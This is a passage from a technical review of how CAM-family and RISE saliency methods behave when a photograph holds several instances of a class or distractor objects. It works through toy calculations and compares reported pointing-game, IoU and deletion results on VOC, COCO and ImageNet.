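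That test used the same threshold for both methods. *Region-CAM* compares them on VOC 2012 with the best threshold for each. Grad-CAM++ was slightly worse there, with a mean IoU over all classes of 43.6% against 44.8% for Grad-CAM. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the second test used a different network and compared the maps with object masks instead of boxes. Still, they fit the idea that Grad-CAM++ mostly brightens weak areas, which a lower threshold on the Grad-CAM map would also include.

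### LayerCAM and evidence against a class

LayerCAM, like HiResCAM, multiplies gradient and activation position by position. *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022), which applies it to voice recognition, gives the formula as

LayerCAM(i) = ReLU( Σₖ ReLU(gₖ(i)) · Aₖ(i) )

LayerCAM differs from HiResCAM only in its inner ReLU, which removes negative gradients before the feature maps are added up. Suppose the target is "dog" and two feature maps are active at the cat. One contributes +2, perhaps because it responds to fur, and the other contributes −5 because it responds to cat faces. HiResCAM adds these to get −3, and the final ReLU leaves the cat blank. LayerCAM discards the −5 and gives the cat a heat of 2.

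ReLU activations are never negative, so before rescaling, LayerCAM's value at every position is at least as high as HiResCAM's. LayerCAM's map highlights positions with some evidence for the class, even where the evidence against it is stronger.

That can help with a second instance. In the earlier example where the cat's face cancelled the small dog's heat, HiResCAM shows nothing at the small dog, while LayerCAM keeps the heat from its fur. A user who wants to find every dog may prefer LayerCAM. It is a drawback when checking whether the model confuses cats with dogs, because LayerCAM puts heat on the cat even when the cat correctly lowers the model's "dog" score.

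Jiang, Zhang and colleagues designed *LayerCAM* to combine maps from several layers. Deep layers give the rough location, and earlier layers add the details. *Region-CAM* notes that the combined maps are often discontinuous, with several peaks inside one object. Counting peaks in a LayerCAM map is therefore a poor way to count instances, since three peaks may belong to one large dog.

### Masking the image or removing a feature map

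Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM avoid gradients and run the model again to see how much each feature map matters. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, use the feature maps themselves as masks:

1. Run the model on the image and keep all feature maps of the chosen layer.
2. Enlarge one feature map to the size of the image, rescale it to values from 0 to 1 and multiply the image by it.
3. Run the model on this masked image. The increase in the target class's output over a baseline image, such as a black one, gives the feature map's weight.
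4. Repeat this for every feature map, add up the weighted maps and apply a ReLU.

Suppose the fur map has an activation of 2 on both the large dog and the cat. The mask then shows both animals and hides the rest. If the "dog" score is 4 higher for the masked image than for a black image, the fur map gets a weight of 4, and both animals get a heat of 4 × 2 = 8. Only the dog raised the score, but the map's single weight applies to both animals.

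Other feature maps don't necessarily correct this. A cat-face map shows only the cat, which hardly raises the "dog" score, so its weight is near zero and it doesn't reduce the heat that the fur map puts on the cat. CAM would give the cat-face map a negative weight, which would remove some of that heat. The published Score-CAM algorithm also applies a softmax to the weights across the feature maps, which makes every weight positive, so no feature map can reduce the heat on a distractor.

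Using the class probability instead of the score reduces the problem. Wang and colleagues show a picture of a dog and a cat in which the map for "tiger cat" covered both animals when they used scores, but only the cat when they used probabilities. The two-class example from the first section suggests why. The probability of "cat" was 0.27 with both animals visible and 0.95 with only the cat visible, so for "cat", a feature map that fires only on the cat gets a much higher weight than one that fires on both. For "dog", the map that fires on both would still get a probability of 0.73. The spill probably shrinks most for the class that the model considers less likely.

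*FD-CAM* (2022) describes Ablation-CAM, by Desai and colleagues, as switching off each feature map in the network in turn and using the change in the score as that map's weight. The weight again applies to the whole map, so if removing the fur map lowers the "dog" score, the heatmap for "dog" also highlights the cat.

When an image contains several instances of a class, showing a region and removing it can give opposite results. In the earlier example, the network's score is 1 if at least one of the two dogs is present. If each dog has its own feature map, Score-CAM shows one dog at a time, gets a score of 1 each time and highlights both. Ablation-CAM removes one dog at a time, but the score doesn't change because the other dog is still there, so it highlights neither. *Poly-CAM* (2022) measures both the increase when a region is shown and the decrease when it is hidden, and includes a version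 that combines them.

Score-CAM has an advantage on images with several objects, although the evidence on photographs is limited. Wang and colleagues argue that it highlights each high-scoring object separately, and support this with one picture in which Grad-CAM highlighted only one object while Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++ highlighted all of them.

### The same photograph under different formulas

In a pooling network, we can work out the results of most of these methods by hand. The table uses the invented numbers from the previous section, where the feature maps for fur, dog snouts and cat faces had weights of 1, 2 and −1 for "dog", and each animal filled one cell of a 7 by 7 grid. It shows the heat after the ReLU as a percentage of the large dog's.

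| Method | Large dog | Cat | Small dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM | 100% | 0% | 13% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 100% | 25% | 13% |
| LayerCAM | 100% | 25% | 13% |
| Ablation-CAM | 100% | 4% | 18% |

The gradient for the cat-face map is negative everywhere, so the map adds nothing to the Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM heatmaps. The cat keeps the heat from its fur and ends up twice as hot as the small dog, whose heat neither method increases.

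Removing a feature map from a pooling network lowers the score by the map's weight times its average activation. Ablation-CAM therefore gives more weight to feature maps that are active over a large area, whereas Grad-CAM++ was meant to do the opposite. This strengthens the highlighting of the small dog here because the fur map covers all three animals, but it would weaken the highlighting of a small dog that had its own feature map.

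### Coarse grids, ReLU and the brightest peak

Changing the weights does not solve some problems. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layers for Grad-CAM as the best compromise between recognizing objects and locating them. Most later methods use the same layers, so in ResNet-50 they share the same 7 by 7 grid.

Enlarging the grid with the usual linear interpolation spreads the heat of a single cell into a peak that fades to zero one cell width away in every direction, so it covers up to 64 by 64 pixels. A dog 20 pixels wide fills about a tenth of that area. Two dogs with equal heat look separate only if a cooler cell lies between them, so their centres have to be about 64 pixels apart. In Score-CAM, the coarse grid also affects the weights, since an enlarged mask for the small dog may uncover part of the cat next to it.

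Heat from a neighbouring object is also a problem for every method, even one that weights each position correctly. In ResNet-50, the area that can influence a last-layer cell is in principle larger than the 224-pixel image, although the centre of that area usually has the most influence.

The final ReLU affects spill less than the steps before it. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM sum positive and negative contributions before the ReLU, so the negative ones can cancel the heat that a distractor gets from shared features. Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM remove negative gradients before summing, so those gradients can't cancel that heat.

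Finally, rescaling to the highest value makes an object's brightness depend on what else is in the photograph. The small dog looks faint next to the large one, but the same heat would appear at full brightness if the small dog were alone in the photograph. If the target class isn't in the picture, the highest value may be tiny and lie on a distractor, which the display will still show in the brightest colour.

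One remedy is to compare unscaled maps with the same colour range. This works for CAM, and for HiResCAM in the networks its proof covers, because the map values are parts of the class score. It works less well for Score-CAM if the weights have gone through a softmax, because they then add up to 1 for every class, and even the unscaled map for an absent class can look strong.

The comparison in *Region-CAM* suggests how much the peak matters. With the best threshold, LayerCAM reached a mean IoU of 54.0% on the VOC 2012 training photographs, and plain CAM reached 46.5%. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, both were just under 27%. *Region-CAM* attributes this to the few very high values in a LayerCAM map, which leave most of the object looking weak after rescaling. Someone viewing the map in standard colours might therefore not notice LayerCAM's advantage.

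### Region-CAM, Fusion-CAM and ADAPT-CAM

Newer methods try to cover objects more completely. Their developers reported all the results below, and either ran the older methods themselves for comparison or took those figures from earlier papers.

*Region-CAM* drops the activations from the formula. It adds up the positive gradients over all feature maps at each position and combines the results from several layers. It then groups positions with similar features into ten clusters and replaces the heat at each position with the average heat of its cluster.

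The clusters depend only on the features, so two dogs at opposite ends of the photograph can fall into the same cluster. If the large dog has 20 cells with a heat of 8 and the small dog has 2 cells with a heat of 1, averaging gives all 22 cells a heat of 7.4, and the small dog would show up as strongly as the large one. But if 6 cells of the cat, which have no heat, fall into the same cluster because of their fur, all three animals get a heat of 5.8. The method repeats the averaging with clusters from earlier layers, which may separate the animals again.

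On photographs that often contain several classes, *Region-CAM* reports the highest mean IoU of the methods it compares:

| Method | VOC 2012, training set | COCO, validation set |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 46.5% | 20.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 44.8% | 26.2% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 43.6% | 25.5% |
| LayerCAM | 54.0% | 31.4% |
| Region-CAM | 60.1% | 36.4% |

These figures do penalize some of the heat that falls on objects of another class. Each pixel is assigned to the class with the most heat there, so heat for "dog" on a cat counts as an error if it exceeds the heat for "cat". But merging two dogs into one region doesn't count as an error, and missing a small dog adds only a few wrong pixels, so the test can't show whether the method handles instances better.

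The gap of 6 percentage points between CAM and Grad-CAM on COCO is also suspicious. CAM requires a pooling network, where the two methods should give identical maps at the last layer. Something other than the formulas must have varied, perhaps the exact layer or the rescaling. This may also explain the small differences between the other methods, though it is less likely to explain Region-CAM's lead of about 5 to 6 points over LayerCAM.

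Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, combine Grad-CAM with Score-CAM. They remove the weakest 10% of pixels from the Grad-CAM map and add the Score-CAM map, weighting each by how much the class probability rises when the model sees only the region it highlights. They then merge this sum, L₁, with the weighted Score-CAM map, L₂, at every pixel:

Fusion = S · max(L₁, L₂) + (1 − S) · (L₁ + L₂)/2, where S = 1 − |L₁ − L₂|

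If the small dog has a value of 0.8 in L₁ and 0 in the other map, the merged value is 0.48, so the dog remains visible. If the cat has a value of 0.6 in both maps, it stays at 0.6. The merged value is never lower than the average of the two maps. Merging can fill in an instance that is missing from one map, but it can't remove heat that appears on a distractor in both maps, which is the kind of error a shared feature map would produce.

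Dekdegue and colleagues tested Fusion-CAM with ResNet-50 on photographs from ImageNet and VOC 2007, among other datasets. Their main measure, average drop, is the percentage by which the class probability falls when the image is multiplied by its heatmap. On VOC 2007 it was 1.6% for Fusion-CAM, 3.0% for Score-CAM and 11.0% for Grad-CAM. A heatmap with the value 1 everywhere would leave the image unchanged and score a perfect 0%, so the measure does not penalize heatmaps for also covering distractors. They also show an example with several instances of one class, where Fusion-CAM covers more of the target than the other methods.

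In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026) present ADAPT-CAM, which adapts its settings to each image rather than choosing between existing CAM methods. It calculates a contribution at every position from the positive gradient and from how much the activation stands out from its surroundings, and reduces this contribution for feature maps whose gradients change quickly. It then ranks the feature maps by their total contributions and gradually scales down the lower-ranked ones, at a rate that depends on the shape of the ranking in each image.

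The final step multiplies each whole feature map by one positive number, so a shared feature map can still highlight both the cat and the dog despite the position-by-position calculation. The ranking could also weaken the highlighting of small instances, because a feature map that fires only on the small dog has few active positions and will tend to have a low total. With the ranking cut-off at 10, the 21st feature map keeps only about 14% of its already low weight.

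Sahar and colleagues used 500 photographs from ImageNet and 500 from a flower dataset, where most pictures show a single class. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average drop was 19% for ADAPT-CAM and 41% for Grad-CAM++, the next best method. ADAPT-CAM barely led in a test that gradually uncovers the most important pixels, scoring 0.530 to Score-CAM's 0.523.

Eshghi and colleagues warn that papers on CAM methods use different protocols, and these two papers are an example. Both report the average drop on ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, but for Grad-CAM it is 26% in *Fusion-CAM* and 54% in the ADAPT-CAM paper. The ranking of methods also changes. Score-CAM has a lower, and so better, average drop than Grad-CAM++ in *Fusion-CAM* (20% against 24%), but a higher one in the ADAPT-CAM paper (49% against 41%). One difference is that Dekdegue and colleagues explained the correct class, while Sahar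 and colleagues explained whichever class the model predicted.

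## How RISE's random masks produce noise and spread heat

RISE gives heat even to locations that have no influence on the model, and each additional instance of the target class brings this background heat closer to the heat on the objects. Noise from the random sampling of masks can then hide the remaining contrast. An averaged gradient or a shared channel weight can't cause these errors, because RISE doesn't use gradients or feature maps.

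### From random masks to a heatmap

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, Petsiuk and colleagues make the heatmap as follows:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and make each cell visible (1) or hidden (0) with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, so that the mask fades gradually between visible and hidden areas.
3. Cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position, which shifts the cells by up to 32 pixels in each direction.
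4. Multiply the image by this mask, run the model on the result and record the probability of the target class.
5. Repeat this with thousands of masks. Then multiply each mask by the probability it produced, average the products and divide by 0.5, the average value of a mask.

Hiding single pixels instead of cells could change the output erratically, and there would be far more combinations to sample. Even a 7 by 7 grid has about 560 trillion patterns, of which RISE samples at most 8,000 with its original settings. The random shift keeps the grid out of the heatmap. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) shows maps made without the shift, with visible grid lines.

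Write M for a random mask, M(i) for its value at location i, and f for the target's probability on the masked image. If every location is either fully visible or fully hidden, the heat at i is

S(i) = E[ f(image × M) | M(i) = 1 ]

This is the average probability over all masks that leave location i visible. RISE estimates it from N masks:

S(i) ≈ 1 / (N · E[M]) · Σₙ f(image × Mₙ) · Mₙ(i)

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 methods that remove parts of the input and measure the effect. It describes RISE's summary as the "mean when included". Occlusion, an older method, instead slides a patch over the image and records the effect of removing one region at a time. If either of two dogs is enough for a high score, Occlusion can therefore miss both, as Ablation-CAM can. RISE's masks hide both dogs about a quarter of the time, so both can get some heat.

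### Why each extra instance lowers the contrast

A toy example illustrates how much heat that is. Its numbers are invented, and its results are calculated, not measured. Each object fills one cell, and each cell is visible in half of the masks. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 1 if at least one of k dogs is visible, and 0 otherwise.

Whenever a particular dog is visible, the probability is 1, so every dog gets a heat of 1. Hiding a patch of grass doesn't change the probability, so the grass gets the average probability over all masks. This is 1 − (1/2)ᵏ, because the probability is 0 only when all k dogs are hidden.

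| Number of dogs | Heat on each dog | Heat on the background | Contrast | Standard error of a background cell with 1,000 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.032 |

The last column follows from the estimator. For a background cell with expected heat S, a mask contributes 2 if the cell and at least one dog are visible, which has a probability of S/2, and otherwise 0. The mean contribution is S and its variance is 2S − S², so the standard error is

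√( S(2 − S) / N )

Each added dog therefore halves the contrast but hardly changes the noise. RISE would need about 21 times as many masks for three dogs to stand out from the noise as clearly as a single dog does. With three dogs and 1,000 masks, the hottest of the 46 background cells would typically rise about half as far above the background as a dog does. With 8,000 masks, it would still rise about a fifth as far.

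Because the heatmap is a sum of smooth masks, this noise appears as chance hot spots about the size of a mask cell rather than as fine speckle. A reader can easily mistake one for a small object.

Some of the noise is avoidable. If the probability hardly changes from mask to mask, RISE's heatmap mostly reflects how often each location happened to be visible. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that the heatmap had a correlation above 0.8 with the plain average of the masks in about 7.4% of cases. They say this happens when hiding different parts of the image gives nearly the same probability, for instance because the target almost fills the image. Many instances of the target spread over the photograph should have the same effect.

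The estimator divides by the expected visibility of a location. Dividing instead by the location's actual visibility, the sum of the mask values there, would remove the pattern of the average mask without running the model again. In the toy model with three dogs and 1,000 masks, this would cut the standard error of a background cell from 0.031 to about 0.015 and leave the contrast at 0.125.

### How softmax turns the background warm

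With softmax, a distractor also affects the heat, because it lowers the target's probability. Suppose the target is a cat and the distractor is a dog. The cat's probability is 1 when only the cat is visible, 0.5 when both animals are visible and 0 when the cat is hidden.

When the cat is visible, the dog is visible half the time, so the cat's heat is the average of 1 and 0.5, or 0.75. A background cell gets half of that, 0.375, because the cat is hidden in half of the masks. When the dog is visible, the cat's probability is either 0.5 or 0, so the dog's heat is the average, 0.25. With a sigmoid, the dog doesn't affect the cat's probability in this example.

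| Output | Heat on the cat (target) | Heat on the dog (distractor) | Heat on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With softmax, the dog is colder than the grass around it, so the competition between classes helps RISE keep heat off distractors. The drawback is that the background can look warm. If the display rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, the dog ends up at 0 and the grass at 0.25. With a sigmoid, both would be at 0.

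The effect is stronger for "dog" in the photograph with two dogs and a cat. If either dog is enough for the model to recognize "dog" and the cat halves the probability, the heat is 0.75 on each dog, 0.56 on the background and 0.375 on the cat. After rescaling, the whole background is half as hot as the dogs, even with an unlimited number of masks. A reader might conclude from the map that the model relies on the grass.

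A simple correction, which needs no extra runs, is to subtract the average probability over all masks, which is the heat of a location with no influence. The background is then at 0, the dogs at about 0.19 and the cat at −0.19, and a colour scale with separate colours for positive and negative values can show the difference. Sakowicz also points out that RISE can make the maps for all classes from the same masked images, since each run returns every class's probability. So a user can compare the "cat" and "dog" maps with almost no extra computation.

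### One cell size for large and small objects

RISE's mask cells have a fixed size, so cells that suit one object can be too large or too small for another in the same photograph. This is a more specific reason for the noise in maps of objects with different sizes than sampling, the cause Petsiuk and colleagues give.

RISE's mask cells are too large to isolate a small dog. Petsiuk and colleagues give the cell size as 32 pixels, but stretching seven cells over 256 pixels makes each nearly 37 pixels wide. Suppose the probability of "dog" rises in proportion to the visibility of a single point on the dog. Because the masks fade gradually and shift at random, nearby locations tend to be visible when that point is, so they also receive heat. By my arithmetic, the heat falls to half its peak about 26 pixels away and to a quarter one cell width away. The resulting blob is about 53 pixels wide at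 half its peak, compared with 32 pixels for a single hot cell in a 7 by 7 CAM map. If the dog is 20 pixels wide, most of its heat lies on the background or on the cat beside it.

A large dog in the same photograph also makes the small one harder to find. The large dog covers many cells, and a model can often recognize it from some of them. If any one of four parts of the large dog is enough for a probability of 1, these parts behave like four instances in the toy model, and the small dog is the fifth. The small dog's contrast with the background is then (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. The large dog is nearly always partly visible, so showing the small one rarely changes the result, even if the model can recognize it.

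Smaller cells give the small dog a more compact blob, but they split the large dog's features across several cells. Suppose the model needs the large dog's whole head, which fills one cell of a 7 by 7 grid and four cells of a 14 by 14 grid. The chance that the entire head is visible falls from 1/2 to 1/16. For a single dog, the contrast falls from 0.5 to 0.06, and RISE would need about ten times as many masks to separate the head from the noise equally well.

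Sakowicz calls this effect "feature slicing" and demonstrates it on a picture of several goldfish. He first drew cells by hand so that each fish had its own, then added a cell border across the hottest fish. The fish that had ranked second became the hottest. How instances rank by heat can therefore depend on where the cell borders fall. RISE's random shifts reduce this problem by moving the borders from mask to mask, but they don't change how large the cells are compared with each object.

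### What the model sees in the hidden areas

RISE hides parts of the image by multiplying them by 0. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) explain in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* that the original method does this after the usual preprocessing, which gives the average colour of the training images the value 0. The hidden areas therefore fade to a dull grey. A user who masks the photograph before preprocessing gets black areas instead, and possibly a different heatmap.

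Brunke and colleagues compared several ways to fill the hidden areas, including black, grey, white and a blurred copy of the image. In one group photograph, the choice of fill changed how many people the heatmap highlighted. In a photograph of a bird, the heatmap highlighted the left wing with one fill and the feet with another. They used 16,384 masks and left out images whose maps differed too much between repeated runs, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain these changes. In a photograph of several people, someone missing from the heatmap may therefore appear when a different fill is used.

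No masking colour is neutral for every model. Klotz and colleagues give an example from aerial images, using Occlusion instead of RISE. A model gave "agricultural land" a probability of 0.90, which rose to 0.99 when they covered part of that land with a black rectangle. The probability was still 0.38 with most of the image covered.

The uncovered fields were probably enough for the model to recognize farmland, which is the same redundancy as with several dogs. That explains why the probability didn't fall, but not why it rose. Klotz and colleagues attribute the rise to the black patch, which makes the image unlike the training data and the model's output unreliable. This is one example, and the covered area may also have contained something that counted against farmland. In either case, a method that takes a drop in probability as a sign of importance would give this part of the field negative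 importance.

The 0.38 would be a problem for RISE too. If a model gives the target a probability of 0.38 even when the target is hidden, this amount appears everywhere in the heatmap. Only the remaining 0.62 can separate the object from the background.

### More masks, fewer visible cells or a finer grid

Using more masks reduces the noise, but halving the standard error takes four times as many masks and four times the computing time. Brunke and colleagues ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 32,768 masks per run, four times the usual number. The three heatmaps agreed closely enough to count as converged for only 389 photographs. The exact share means little, because the researchers chose the threshold by judgement, based on the most common distance between maps and a check by eye. Still, the extra masks clearly didn't stabilize every map.

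Sakowicz used the pointing game, which measures how often the hottest point lies inside a box around an object of the target class. He used 200 ImageNet photographs, 58 of which contained several instances, and averaged the results over eight combinations of grid size and share of visible cells.

| Masks | RISE, one instance | RISE, several instances |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 62% |
| 500 | 84% | 71% |
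| 1,000 | 85% | 72% |
| 4,000 | 87% | 73% |

Most of the gain comes from the first 500 masks. The gap between the two groups is about as large with 4,000 masks as with 100, so noise can't be the main reason for it. The cells may be too large for the smaller objects, or the model may rely on something outside the boxes.

Pihlgren and Främling found a similar pattern with a different measure in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024). They removed pixels from each image, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and took the difference between the model's average probabilities for the two orders, where a larger difference is better. With RISE's formula and random masks, the difference was 16.0 percentage points with 50 masks, 22.9 with 400 and 25.6 with 4,000 or 8,000. Going from 400 masks to 4,000 or 8,000 takes 10 to 20 times as many model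 runs and adds less than 3 points.

Showing fewer cells at a time may work better when an image contains several instances. If each cell is visible with probability p, the contrast in the toy model with k dogs is (1 − p)ᵏ. With three dogs, it rises from 0.125 at p = 0.5 to 0.73 at p = 0.1, because a mask now often shows one dog without the others. The noise also increases, but by less than the contrast. With 1,000 masks, it reaches about 0.05 on the background and 0.09 on the dogs.

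Some evidence suggests that this works on real photographs. For a goldfish picture in Brunke and colleagues' work, the three runs never agreed at p = 0.5 but did at p = 0.1, although only after nearly all of the 32,768 masks. On Sakowicz's 200 photographs, lowering p from 0.5 to 0.25 with a 7 by 7 grid raised RISE's pointing accuracy from 85% to 89%. But a model that needs to see several cells at once may rarely recognize anything in such a heavily masked image.

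A finer grid also helps up to a point. In the same test with p = 0.5, RISE's accuracy was 71% with 4 by 4 cells, 79% with 5 by 5, 85% with 7 by 7 and 86% with 9 by 9. In a smaller experiment, Sakowicz found that finer grids improved accuracy for images with several instances but reduced it for those with one, possibly because small cells cut up large objects. Brunke and colleagues show two examples in which finer grids produced separate peaks on individual dogs. The finer grid made repeated runs more alike in one example and less alike in the other. Sakowicz warns that grids with more than 12 cells per side give noisy maps unless there are more than 10,000 masks.

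### Cells that are not square

Sakowicz's method, VRISE, replaces the square cells with irregular polygons. It scatters random points over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearest point, which produces a Voronoi mesh. He expected irregular cells to fit around objects more precisely, especially when the cells are large. VRISE uses many different meshes instead of shifting one grid, and it excludes masks that show or hide the entire image. Such masks almost never occur with RISE's standard settings, but they make up 38% of the masks on a 3 by 3 grid with a tenth of the cells visible.

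He compared VRISE with RISE on all 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. Besides the pointing game, he used two tests that follow the target's probability while pixels change in order of their heat. Deletion removes the hottest pixels first, and a lower average probability is better. Insertion adds them to a blurred image, and a higher one is better. These are the results for ResNet-50 with 8,000 masks:

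| Instances | Deletion, RISE | Deletion, VRISE | Insertion, RISE | Insertion, VRISE | Pointing, RISE | Pointing, VRISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.667 | 0.674 | 88.7% | 87.4% |
| 2 to 4 | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.638 | 0.646 | 84.6% | 83.5% |
| 5 or more | 0.132 | 0.121 | 0.600 | 0.610 | 75.9% | 73.9% |

VRISE is slightly better than RISE on deletion and insertion, and its advantage is somewhat larger on photographs with several instances. It is slightly worse at pointing in every group. The differences between the methods are much smaller than the differences between photographs with one instance and those with five or more. Sakowicz couldn't reproduce the higher insertion scores that Petsiuk and colleagues had published, but the comparison should still be fair because he ran both methods himself.

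He finds it paradoxical that pointing gets worse when there are more objects to hit, and he attributes this to the boxes together covering slightly less of the image, 42% with five or more instances compared with 49% for one. That difference seems too small to explain a drop of 13 percentage points. The average single box shrinks much more, from 49% to 8% of the image, so the mismatch between cells and objects probably matters more. The lower contrast in the toy model would also contribute to the drop.

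The polygons helped most with large cells. In the test with 200 photographs, VRISE's pointing accuracy was 4 to 5 percentage points above RISE's with 16 cells, but 2 to 3 points below with 81. Sakowicz also found that the strength of the blur at the cell borders, which VRISE can set separately from the cell size, affected quality more than the polygons did. VRISE generates masks more slowly than RISE because making the mesh, drawing the cells and blurring them each take about as long as RISE's single enlargement step. Both methods need the same number of model runs.

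Pihlgren and Främling replaced the grid cells with about 49 segments per image, made with SLIC, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Averaged over all their sampling methods and numbers of masks, the score for RISE's formula rose from 17.6 percentage points with the standard grid to 18.8 with the segments. The segments require a Gaussian blur instead of the grid's interpolation, but that change had almost no effect by itself (17.8).

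Colour segments could help with several objects, because their borders often follow an animal's outline. A white cat and a brown dog would rarely share a segment, but two brown dogs side by side might. With 49 segments, the average segment has about 1,000 pixels, so a very small object, such as a dog of 20 by 20 pixels, may still not get its own. Pihlgren and Främling tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs but didn't report results by number of objects. The method needs new masks for every photograph, while RISE can reuse its grids. It also lacks RISE's random shifts, so a badly placed border stays in the same place in every mask.

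### Giving unnatural images less weight

Qiu and colleagues' RISE+ keeps the masks but gives less weight to masked images that look unlike the training data. A second network gives each masked image an inlier score. The score is 0 if the image resembles the known classes no more than a completely grey picture does, and 1 if it resembles them at least as much as the original photograph does. RISE+ multiplies the target's probability by this score before averaging the masks. If a model still gives farmland a high probability when the image is nearly blank, RISE+ gives that result little weight.

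The improvement was largest where RISE returns little more than the average mask. In these cases, ResNet-50's pointing accuracy rose from 79% to 95% on ImageNet and from 53% to 93% on PASCAL VOC. On ordinary samples the gains were small, from 95.8% to 97.0% on ImageNet and from 87.6% to 88.8% on VOC. With VGG16 on VOC, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.0%.

Deletion scores are less favourable. On ImageNet they improved by 1% to 3%, but on VOC they became 13% worse for ResNet-50 and 29% worse for VGG16. Qiu and colleagues argue that deletion is unreliable because it also gives the model unnatural images, and they propose a corrected version on which RISE+ scores better in every comparison. But the corrected version multiplies the probabilities by the same inlier scores that RISE+ uses, which favours RISE+. Qiu and colleagues also asked 39 people to choose between pairs of maps, and the participants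 clearly preferred RISE+. However, they selected the pictures only from those where the two maps visibly differed, and a preference doesn't show which map is more faithful.

The weighting may also put heat on distractors. In the sigmoid example, the cat's probability doesn't depend on the dog. Suppose the inlier score is 1 when both animals are visible, as in the original photograph, but 0.5 when only the cat is visible. The heat for "cat" is then 0.75 on the cat, 0.5 on the dog and 0.375 on the background. The dog is warmer than the background only because showing it raises the inlier score. This wouldn't happen if the cat alone matched the training data as well as both animals together, which is plausible because the score depends on the best match to any single class. Qiu and colleagues don't separate photographs with distractors from the rest, so their results don't show whether it happens.

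RISE+ also takes the most computation to set up of these remedies. Training the second network, which is needed only once per dataset, took 68 minutes for VOC and 144 hours for ImageNet on four GPUs. Every masked image must then pass through that network as well as the model.

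## Tests on photographs: the pointing game, overlap and deletion scores

In the pointing game on ordinary photographs, small targets and distractors lower the scores of RISE and Grad-CAM by about the same amount. The gap between the two methods is smaller than this drop, and which one scores higher depends on the network and the dataset. The pointing game uses only a single pixel of each heatmap. Overlap, deletion and insertion scores use the whole map but have other weaknesses when a photograph contains several objects.

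### What the hottest pixel can show

In the standard pointing game, researchers make a heatmap for each class annotated in a photograph and count a hit if the heatmap's hottest pixel lies on an object of that class. Petsiuk and colleagues average the hit rate over the classes.

*Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) describes the pointing game's difficult subset as the cases in which the target fills less than 25% of the image and a distractor is also present. In a sample of 457 cases from PASCAL VOC, 160 (35%) were difficult.

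If the "dog" heatmap for our photograph peaks on the large dog's snout, it scores a hit in the pointing game, even if the heat on the cat reaches 95% of the peak value and the small dog has none. Heat that spills outside the target changes the result only if the peak moves there too, and missing one instance has no effect as long as the peak is on another instance.

A miss is also hard to interpret. The peak may lie on a distractor or on empty grass, and the accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. The game also includes classes that the model fails to recognize. If a model gives a photograph a low "dog" score because it failed to detect the only dog, even a perfectly faithful heatmap may peak elsewhere.

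### RISE and Grad-CAM on VOC and COCO

The usual test sets are the 4,952 test photographs of VOC 2007 and the validation photographs of COCO 2014, where objects tend to be smaller. Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with CAM on both in 2018, but they ran only RISE themselves and took the CAM scores from an earlier paper. A year later, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, ran RISE and Grad-CAM side by side in TorchRay, their software library for such comparisons. These are the results for ResNet-50:

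| Method | Year | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 2018 | 90.60% | – | 58.4% | – |
| RISE | 2018 | 88.94% | – | 55.58% | – |
| Grad-CAM | 2019 | 90.4% | 82.3% | 57.3% | 52.3% |
| RISE | 2019 | 86.4% | 78.8% | 54.7% | 50.0% |
| Centre of the image | 2019 | 69.6% | 42.4% | 27.8% | 19.5% |

The last row shows how easy the full VOC test is, since pointing at the centre of every photograph scores 69.6% without any model. On the difficult subset this score falls to 42.4%, and RISE's lead over the centre point grows from 17 to 36 percentage points. The difficult subset is therefore a better test of whether a heatmap contains information about the target's location.

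RISE scored 2.5 points lower on VOC in 2019 than in 2018 with the same type of network, a larger difference than the 1.7 points between CAM and RISE in the 2018 comparison. Petsiuk and colleagues repeated RISE three times with new masks and found a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so the random masks probably don't explain the drop. Implementation details seem to matter as much as the choice between these two methods.

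CAM and Grad-CAM, by contrast, have nearly the same scores, as expected for a pooling network, although the figures come from different groups. HiResCAM is not in the table, but at the last convolutional layer of such a network its scores would match Grad-CAM's.

### Harder photographs and the gap between methods

Fong and colleagues also tested VGG16. The next table separates the effect of the difficult cases from the difference between the methods. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative lead means RISE was ahead.

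| Network and dataset | RISE's drop on difficult cases | Grad-CAM's drop | Grad-CAM's lead, all cases | Grad-CAM's lead, difficult cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, VOC | 7.6 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| ResNet-50, COCO | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| VGG16, VOC | 11.8 | 12.6 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| VGG16, COCO | 5.5 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

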